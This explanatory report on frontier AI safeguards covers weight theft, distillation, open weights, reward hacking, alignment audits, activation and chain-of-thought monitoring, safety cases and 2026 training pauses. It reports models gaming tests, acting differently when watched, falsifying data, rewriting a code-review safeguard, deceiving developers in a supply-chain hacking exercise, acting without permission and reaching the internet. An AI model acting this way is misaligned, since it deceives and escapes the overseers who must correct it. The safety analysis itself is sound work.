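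Fortune reports that one of those safeguards, which Anthropic had disclosed deep inside a 319-page document, angered AI researchers and other users until the company promised to be more open about it. Scientists who don't know that a filter has weakened or blocked an answer may trust a bad result instead of looking elsewhere.

A model that a company withholds from customers but uses internally can still cause accidents, and a thief can still steal it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had no plans to sell Model 2, an unreleased model that its own staff used heavily.

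### Protecting the weights and the model's abilities

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot undo the theft, so every safeguard that runs on its servers depends on keeping the weights secret.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how many issues remain or how many would have helped a thief. Customers barely notice these protections, which mainly affect the developer by restricting how its researchers work and slowing its schedule. Better security for the model weights was one reason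 Anthropic delayed its next model.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training its own model to imitate the original's answers. This is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it to Claude through fake accounts, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic competes with these companies. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a copy, whoever makes it. Anthropic also found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about weapons or hacking.

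Anthropic says that one of the companies, Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Strict safeguards on one model may therefore just lead a copier to switch to another. To make copying harder, Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, but this also takes away one way for honest customers to check how it reached an answer.

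### Responding after abuse

When a safeguard fails, the developer can ban the account, warn the victims, tell other developers and governments what it found, and train its classifiers to recognise the pattern. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and used what it learned to update its classifiers. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses in those classifiers.

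A fast response matters because attacks move quickly. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. Their group also used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks. A ban after three weeks may protect later victims but doesn't help earlier ones.

Banned users also return. Anthropic shut down the virologists' reseller in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and then changed his service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic had shared its findings with the affected developers, and such sharing is probably the only response that could work against someone who moves between developers.

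Some software built with an AI model keeps working after the model's developer bans the user. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system runs on the service's own computers with a locally installed model. To prevent this kind of misuse, the AI developer has to notice it while the customer is still building the software.

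The base-rate problem applies to bans as well. Closing an account by mistake can do more harm than blocking a question by mistake, because it can stop a small company's work rather than delay a customer by a minute. A developer can reasonably block an exchange on weak evidence, but it should have a person review the account's wider activity before closing it, and it should offer an appeal.

### What open weights change

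Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because other people can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't check accounts or filter requests. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests before release, but Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which people have altered to remove refusals and shared online. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told the outlet that the alteration doesn't make a model more capable but lets it answer questions it would have refused. A developer should therefore test a model without its refusals before publishing the weights.

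Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A September report by Mozilla put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware. Mathur cites a longer estimate from Amodei of six to 12 months, but that is the gap between American and Chinese models, and not every Chinese model is open. If four months is right, anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as Astra by about January 2027. General capability may be a poor guide to a particular skill such as hacking, so the delay for that skill could be shorter or longer.

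A restricted release therefore mostly delays the danger, and how much it helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If Astra's testers use those months to find and fix flaws in widely used software, attackers with an equally capable open model will have fewer to exploit.

Open models also have many benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and a company can adapt one to its work at lower cost. If a closed model refuses a security researcher's legitimate request, the researcher can use an open one instead. Outside scientists can study the weights directly, and no single company can raise the price or withdraw the model. These benefits are practical reasons to share the worry of Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun about letting a few organizations control AI.

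The companies that warn most loudly about open models also lose customers to them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety views are sincere, but that governments should not let them form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of American calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". The danger may still be real, and Flick thinks the harm that altered models could do outweighs their research value. But both criticisms are good reasons to want evidence about a particular model from someone who doesn't sell a rival product.

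Most of the evidence so far concerns closed models, partly because their developers can see how customers use them, which publishers of weights usually can't. This evidence gives little reason to keep the weights of an ordinary coding assistant secret, since similar models are already available. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because a company can withdraw access to a model after a mistake but can't recall published weights.

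## Preventing loss of control

Sandboxes limit what a model can reach, and customer checks limit who can use it. Both also help against loss of control, but a developer that relied on them alone would need them to hold against every later, stronger model. The developer therefore also has to work on the model itself, so that it does not act against the people responsible for it. The main obstacle is misalignment, a difference between what a model pursues and what its developers or users want it to pursue.

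"Pursue" here describes behaviour, not feelings. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that its moves keep leading towards it whatever the opponent does.

### How training produces the wrong goal

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software and scores each attempt by whether the program's tests pass. Attempts that try to fix the program pass 30% of the time. Attempts that rewrite the tests to accept the broken program pass 90% of the time, but at first they make up only 1% of the model's attempts.

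In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its average score. Cheating scores three times as well as honest work, so the odds of cheating triple every round:

odds of cheating after *n* rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 3ⁿ

The model cheats in 71% of its attempts after five rounds and in more than 98% after eight. The developer wanted working programs but measured only whether they passed tests, so training unintentionally reinforced cheating.

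A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent on thousands of simulated orders and rewards it for choosing the cheapest approved supplier. In every simulated order, the cheapest supplier is also approved. An agent that pursues "cheapest approved" and an agent that pursues "cheapest" therefore get identical scores, so training does not favor the first. The two agents behave differently only when the cheapest supplier for a real order is unapproved.

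The same ambiguity can make a model's behaviour depend on whether anyone is watching. If the repair agent's developer starts inspecting some attempts and penalising any cheating it finds, the agent can avoid the penalty either by never rewriting tests or by rewriting them only when it sees no sign of an inspection. The second approach scores higher if the agent can tell when it is being inspected. A model with a long-term plan to deceive would behave the same way.

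### Why greater capability raises the stakes

A more capable model finds more ways to score highly, including some that its developers never thought of. It can also do more in pursuit of a wrong goal. A weak purchasing agent with the wrong goal buys from the wrong supplier, while a stronger one might change the list of approved suppliers. Many goals are also easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system could resist correction even if training never rewarded resistance itself.

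Recursive self-improvement adds the danger that one model passes its faults on to the next. Suppose each generation of AI trains its successor, with an illustrative 5% chance each time of introducing a serious misalignment that nobody notices. After ten generations, the chance that no such error has occurred is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Later checks might catch an old error, but a misaligned model might be doing the checking.

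*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI systems to do alignment research can fail even if they don't sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many tasks with no clear measure of success, such as judging whether a set of experiments supports a conclusion. People and AI systems may overlook the same errors in such work, leading the developer to train a misaligned successor while believing that it is aligned. This is worse than finding no solution, because a developer that knows it has failed can still stop.

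### Better rewards and training environments

The obvious remedy for the repair agent is to catch its cheating. If the grader catches a share *c* of the successful cheats and gives them zero, cheating earns an average of 0.9 × (1 − *c*). This is less than the 0.3 for honest work only if the grader catches more than two-thirds. If a caught cheat instead loses a point, the average is

0.9 × (1 − c) − 0.9 × c = 0.9 − 1.8c

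and catching just over one-third is enough. A penalty thus lets an imperfect grader discourage cheating on average. But if there is one kind of cheat that the grader never recognises, that kind still earns 0.9 and will spread. The developer also has to change the environment, for instance by storing the tests where the agent can't edit them.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend having both AI agents and people check training tasks for faults, and having graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. For GPT-6 Astra, the company also changed the mix of pretraining data and taught the model from many worked examples of how its rules apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

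To test the result, OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic email, sales, web-browsing and project-management software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated to induce mistakes, but every task could be completed safely. Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, produced a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI then repeated the tests with the policy that customers' agents receive by default, which specifies when the model should stop and ask for approval.

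| Outcome | Sol | Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The improvement is large, but customers will notice less of it than the headline figures show, because the policy had already removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes. The policy helped Astra much less and did not improve its handling of data. OpenAI chose the tasks because they were difficult, so these percentages don't represent rates in ordinary use.

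A new model can also behave worse than the one before it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission.

### Letting AI search for the remedies

Finding a better training method takes researchers many slow rounds of trial and error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking, and assigned five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour,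 and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

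(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

or 40%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on an extra test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. As with the purchasing agent, a single test leaves too many ways to score well.

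Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers experienced in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates its quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

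In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet received most of its alignment training. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for this score, which covered only the ten failures.

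Another AI system read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In a few, an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

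This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that people already know how to measure. But the remedies were partial, and in two runs on sycophancy the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive. A fixed test decided whether each method had succeeded, so the trial did not cover the kind of work that worries Bowkis and colleagues. An agent would also have far fewer attempts to learn from when failures take days of work to appear, so alignment research could fall behind capability research even if both were automated.

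### Alignment audits

An alignment audit looks for bad behaviour that the developer may not have anticipated. Auditors put the model in invented situations where misbehaviour would be useful or easy, vary the details and examine what it does. They can automate much of this by having a second model play the user and a third judge the conversation.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm the false data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, its true rate under those instructions is probably below one in 6,700.

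Apollo still did not count the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. These remarks appeared in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. For the older GPT-5.5, they appeared in 28% of samples at the first setting.

A developer can make its tests more realistic by building them from past work. OpenAI took 54,218 old coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off partway through, and had the models Sol and Astra continue it with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra encountered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live and rewrote it to allow an exception. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Astra still received 57% fewer serious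 flags than Sol on tasks where neither mentioned it, so openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

Audits also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that testing before internal use had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests from those failures.

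### Good behaviour at the office, attacks in a cyber test

Tests of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a less reassuring result than OpenAI's workplace tests. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises to see whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The whole setting was simulated, with other AI models producing the responses of every website and tool.

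In some runs, Astra invented false identities and made useful contributions to an outside project to win the trust of the project's developers before offering them malicious code. The system card reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited internet use.

Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. The system card gives no result on this exercise for Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it doesn't show whether Astra improved.

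The office and AISI results are compatible because OpenAI's office tasks all had a safe solution, while AISI's exercises put the model under the pressure of repeated failure. Astra behaved almost perfectly under an explicit ban, which suggests it had learned to obey stated limits better than to infer unstated ones. OpenAI's honeypot tests also used very hard hacking tasks, and Astra passed them without a single attack, but they offered only two planted services to attack, while AISI's exercises offered what looked like the open internet.

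A model needs skill as well as willingness to complete an attack. Suppose, using invented rates, that an older model attempts an attack in 20% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while a newer model attempts an attack in 10% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The older model completes an attack in 2% of runs and the newer one in 8%, even though the newer one tries half as often. As a model becomes more capable, its developer therefore has to make it more restrained just to keep the harm constant.

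Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI is testing whether that was the reason. Even if it was, that would not be very reassuring, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly decided that it was in a simulation before its package ran on real computers.

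The AISI result is narrow in scope, but it matters for preventing loss of control because a developer can greatly lower the average rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work while the rate in a rare, high-pressure situation stays high. One such situation, a swarm of agents stuck on impossible tasks, led to the Hugging Face incident.

### Looking inside the model

An audit shows how a model behaves in the situations the auditors try. Researchers also want to know why it behaves that way, since different goals can produce the same good behaviour. As a model processes text, each unit in its network produces a number called an activation. Researchers can record the activations while a model tells known lies and truths, then train a simple program to distinguish the two patterns. If the program works on new cases, it may detect a lie that the model's words don't reveal.

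Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour by editing patterns in its activations. To prevent jailbreaks, the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment often combined ordinary safety training with editing a "refusal direction", a pattern of activations linked to refusing requests.

OpenAI has put one such method into regular use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's activations at every token (a small piece of text) it produces. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

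For now, activation classifiers are a useful extra check, but they can't prove that a model has the right goals, because they recognise patterns without explaining those goals. A classifier trained on crude lies may miss subtle ones, or may react to something that happened to accompany the lies in its examples, such as a nervous tone. To measure how much hidden misbehaviour it catches, researchers need cases where they know the model misbehaved and hid it. They can create such cases deliberately, but can't be sure that these resemble the ones that arise naturally.

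### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading this reasoning can reveal a bad intention before it causes harm, and can distinguish a mistake from deliberate underperformance, which may otherwise look identical. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect such problems from a model's reasoning and actions.

Written reasoning is only useful if training does not reward or penalise it. If a grader penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, the repair agent could raise its score by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders.

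OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. To test monitoring, researchers had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. They then compared the reply with the truth. Monitors generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and left out the evidence they needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra's reasoning was longer, but on some tasks it remained. In a few medical questions, the hint changed Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning sounded independent of the hint.

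OpenAI also measured how well a model can control its reasoning when a user asks it to, for instance by avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But its ability to control its reasoning on request is an early warning, because monitors depend on the chain of thought being hard for a model to shape.

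The cause of the decline in monitorability is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train on the chain of thought, and notes that Astra can solve many more tasks without writing any reasoning. If this ability explains the decline, monitorability may keep falling as models improve. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned.

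A model's behaviour can improve while its reasoning becomes harder to read, and vice versa. But the second finding weakens some of the evidence for the first, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation with 54,218 coding tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may reflect a change in what Astra wrote rather than in what it did. The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% in the workplace tests is stronger evidence of better behaviour, since those tests counted outcomes such as an unauthorised payment.

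### Putting the evidence into a safety case

When results conflict, a developer needs a way to assess them together. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into steps that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each step.

For example, a developer might claim that its staff can use a new model to write code for three months without a serious risk of losing control of it.

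| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely goes beyond its task | Audits on 50,000 realistic tasks | The model recognises audits and behaves better in them |
| If it does, staff will notice in time | Trials in which monitors had to find planted misbehaviour | Its reasoning omits what the monitors need |
| If staff notice, they can stop it | Timed shutdown drills and a list of every system the model can reach | A connection missing from the list |

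The format makes it easier to see what a new finding changes. If the model turns out to be harder to monitor than its predecessor, the old evidence no longer supports the second step. The developer then has to run new trials or make a smaller claim, such as that the model is safe to use without internet access. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise defines a safety case by its context, so a case for training a model in a sandbox does not cover its use by staff.

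In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Developers could long rely on capability tests to make the first argument because, as AISI explains on its page about safety cases, existing models lacked the capabilities for irreversible loss of control. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and the other three depend on less settled evidence from audits, monitors and activations.

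On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Besides rules for graders and sandboxes, its guidelines call for limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and for blocking training when a model exceeds them. They also call for records of agents' work that nobody can alter and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

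Requiring a safety case before a training run continues improves on writing a report when the model is ready to sell, because some of the danger arises during training. thezvi thinks full adoption would put developers far ahead of where they are now, but doubts whether it would be enough. A safety case can also be wrong. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and aims instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A developer that writes the argument, gathers the evidence and decides whether it is convincing could easily miss the same mistake at every step.

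### Whether present methods can be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks present methods could not make a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) safe, however carefully they were used. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training selects a model for its behaviour, and that many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. Once the system is powerful enough to have new options, those goals would lead to very different results, most of them bad for people. The system would also have reason to prevent anyone from correcting it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but the first failure of a superintelligence could leave nobody able to try again.

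Their best-known evidence is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet produced people who enjoy sweeteners and use contraception. They also point to the odd behaviour of existing models and to space probes that failed after launch, when engineers could no longer reach them. The evolution analogy is suggestive but loose, because developers inspect their results and adjust their methods, and evolution involves neither. Their claim cannot be tested decisively because no superintelligence exists.

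Amodei, by contrast, writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", as thezvi quotes him. He cites Anthropic's record of commercial sacrifices, and he promises to stop if the company could no longer build AI safely. This is some evidence that a company can be careful, but it doesn't show that care is enough. thezvi similarly complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI can be safe, and never explains how he would find out if he were wrong.

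The results from Chen and colleagues and from OpenAI's workplace tests support Amodei's view better than his own essay does, because they show that developers can find a failure, train against it and see the improvement carry over to new situations. AISI's exercise and the loss of monitorability fit MIRI's view better, because a model that behaved well in familiar settings behaved badly in an unusual one, and its reasoning became less informative as it grew more capable. All of this evidence comes from systems that people could still switch off and retrain. The two sides disagree mostly about how much people can learn from such systems about one they could not switch off.

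That disagreement is partly testable. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from what researchers know about the current one. If developers published such forecasts and were right for several generations in a row, Amodei's confidence would be much easier to share. So far, failures in a model its own staff were using have surprised OpenAI, and GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at the things its predecessor had improved on. In its November account, OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and depends heavily on sandboxes and other security measures instead.

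## Deciding whether to train, use or release a model

A developer that can't fully rely on its safeguards has to decide how much doubt to accept before going ahead. It faces this decision before a large training run, before its own staff use the model, before release, and repeatedly afterward.

### The four decision points

| Decision | Main evidence | Options besides going ahead | What the developer can still undo |
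|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Earlier and smaller models, security checks, tests of the training tasks | Postpone, shrink or redesign the run | Almost everything, unless the model escapes or someone steals it |
| Before internal deployment | Tests and audits of the model itself, trials of the monitors | Limit it to a few staff, cut off the internet, keep it away from AI research | Staff access, but not the work the model has already done |
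| Before release | The same tests, staff experience, attacks on the filters | Withhold some abilities, weaken the model, postpone or cancel | Access to a closed model; very little once the weights are public |
| After release | Real use, incidents, reports from outsiders | Tighten filters, remove a feature, withdraw the model | Future use of a closed model, but not past harm |

The evidence about a model gets better at each step, but mistakes get harder to undo. Before training, the developer has no model to test and must extrapolate from earlier ones. After release, it can study how customers use the model, but by then a mistake may already have hurt someone, and customers who have built products on the model will object if the developer withdraws it.

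The two main stages of training also carry different dangers. During pretraining, the model only predicts text, so it is unlikely to break into anything. The developer mainly needs to be able to protect the weights from theft and control the resulting model. During reinforcement learning, agents act on computers and may find a way onto the internet. The developer therefore needs to decide again before reinforcement learning starts, even if it was right to approve pretraining.

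Internal use is easy to cut back. When the model for very long tasks failed in unexpected ways, OpenAI suspended staff access to it. OpenAI later restored only some of that access, and added monitoring of whole sessions and more ways for users to see and control what the model was doing. But suspending access doesn't undo the model's earlier work. If the model wrote training tasks for its successor, someone has to check them.

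Publishing weights is the hardest decision to reverse, so it calls for a worst-case test. OpenAI ran one for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by training it further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the altered model on most of the biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss-120b would add little danger. The test was sensible, but it only covers attackers who are no better at this kind of training than OpenAI's staff.

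### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the company's leaders. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025 the company put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. A spokesperson said rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation may also make the group's leaders less independent, since after a year they again depend on executives whose launch they may have opposed.

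OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. Davidson's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes the committee's job as evaluating the company's safeguards and recommending improvements. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. So directors can formally overrule the chief executive about a release. That power doesn't obviously extend to training or internal use, where OpenAI's accidents of 2026 happened. To use it, directors also need to hear about a danger in time, and they rely mostly on the executives they would be overruling to tell them.

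Anthropic's 2024 policy left the final judgment to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", another executive. In February 2025, members of the safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Amodei still postponed the launch, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. If the tests had confirmed the team's fear and the safeguards weren't ready, company policy would have called for a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing it further.

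The system worked in that case, but the chief executive agreed with his safety staff, so it doesn't show what would have happened if he had disagreed. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, to choose a majority of the company's directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop one launch.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves decisions to an "appropriate governance function" that it doesn't name, so an outsider can't tell whether that body could overrule Demis Hassabis, the chief executive. Because Google owns the company, his superiors there could presumably block or force a launch against his wishes.

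Of these bodies, only OpenAI's board committee has a publicly stated power to delay a particular release against the chief executive's wishes. None of the three companies has published a rule giving its safety staff the same power. There are reasonable objections to such a rule. People whose only job is to find danger may block too many releases, and a chief executive who expects a veto may appoint someone who will never use it. As a compromise, a developer could let the head of safety alone impose a two-week delay, and require a chief executive who cancels it to explain why in writing to the board. Safety staff would gain time to finish a test, and directors would hear about the disagreement before the launch.

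### What developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause came in stages. Right after discovering its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold that day while staff did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved work into more secure environments. This was sensible because that research may produce the evidence needed to restart the rest.

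The second pause followed an escape in September, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Reports disagree about the date. A syndicated report on NDTV gives 2 September, but OpenAI's own report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), gives 20 September. The later date also fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The correct date is therefore 20 September, and 2 September is probably a misprint.

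OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later in a separate decision. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused. The company gave up this version but kept most of the work behind it, since it hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models.

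Anthropic's summer pauses were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable.

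| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests; work that met the new controls | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
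| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Attempts by agents to break out, as a security test | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Release of this version | Sales of GPT-6 Astra; plans to train the base model further | None, because OpenAI cancelled the version | One upgrade |
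| Anthropic's summer pauses | Models broke into three organisations' systems | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Unclear | Several weeks for the riskier training |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research | Satisfactory progress by January 2027 | At least six weeks |
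| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Completion of each new frontier model | The model's use in capability research | Capability research without the new model | 14 days have passed | Two weeks without the new model's help |

The cancelled release is the clearest case of a safety test changing a product, but it may not have been much of a sacrifice. Altman said on CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Even a company with no interest in safety might hold back an assistant that misreports what it has done. Customers also still had a recent model to buy, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier.

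Anthropic's pretraining delay would be a more useful precedent than a pause that follows an accident, which comes too late for the victims. But the delay is harder to check, because outsiders know about Anthropic's higher standard only from Anthropic, while they learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face itself.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a developer is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of its closest rival. A six-week delay uses up

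6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46%

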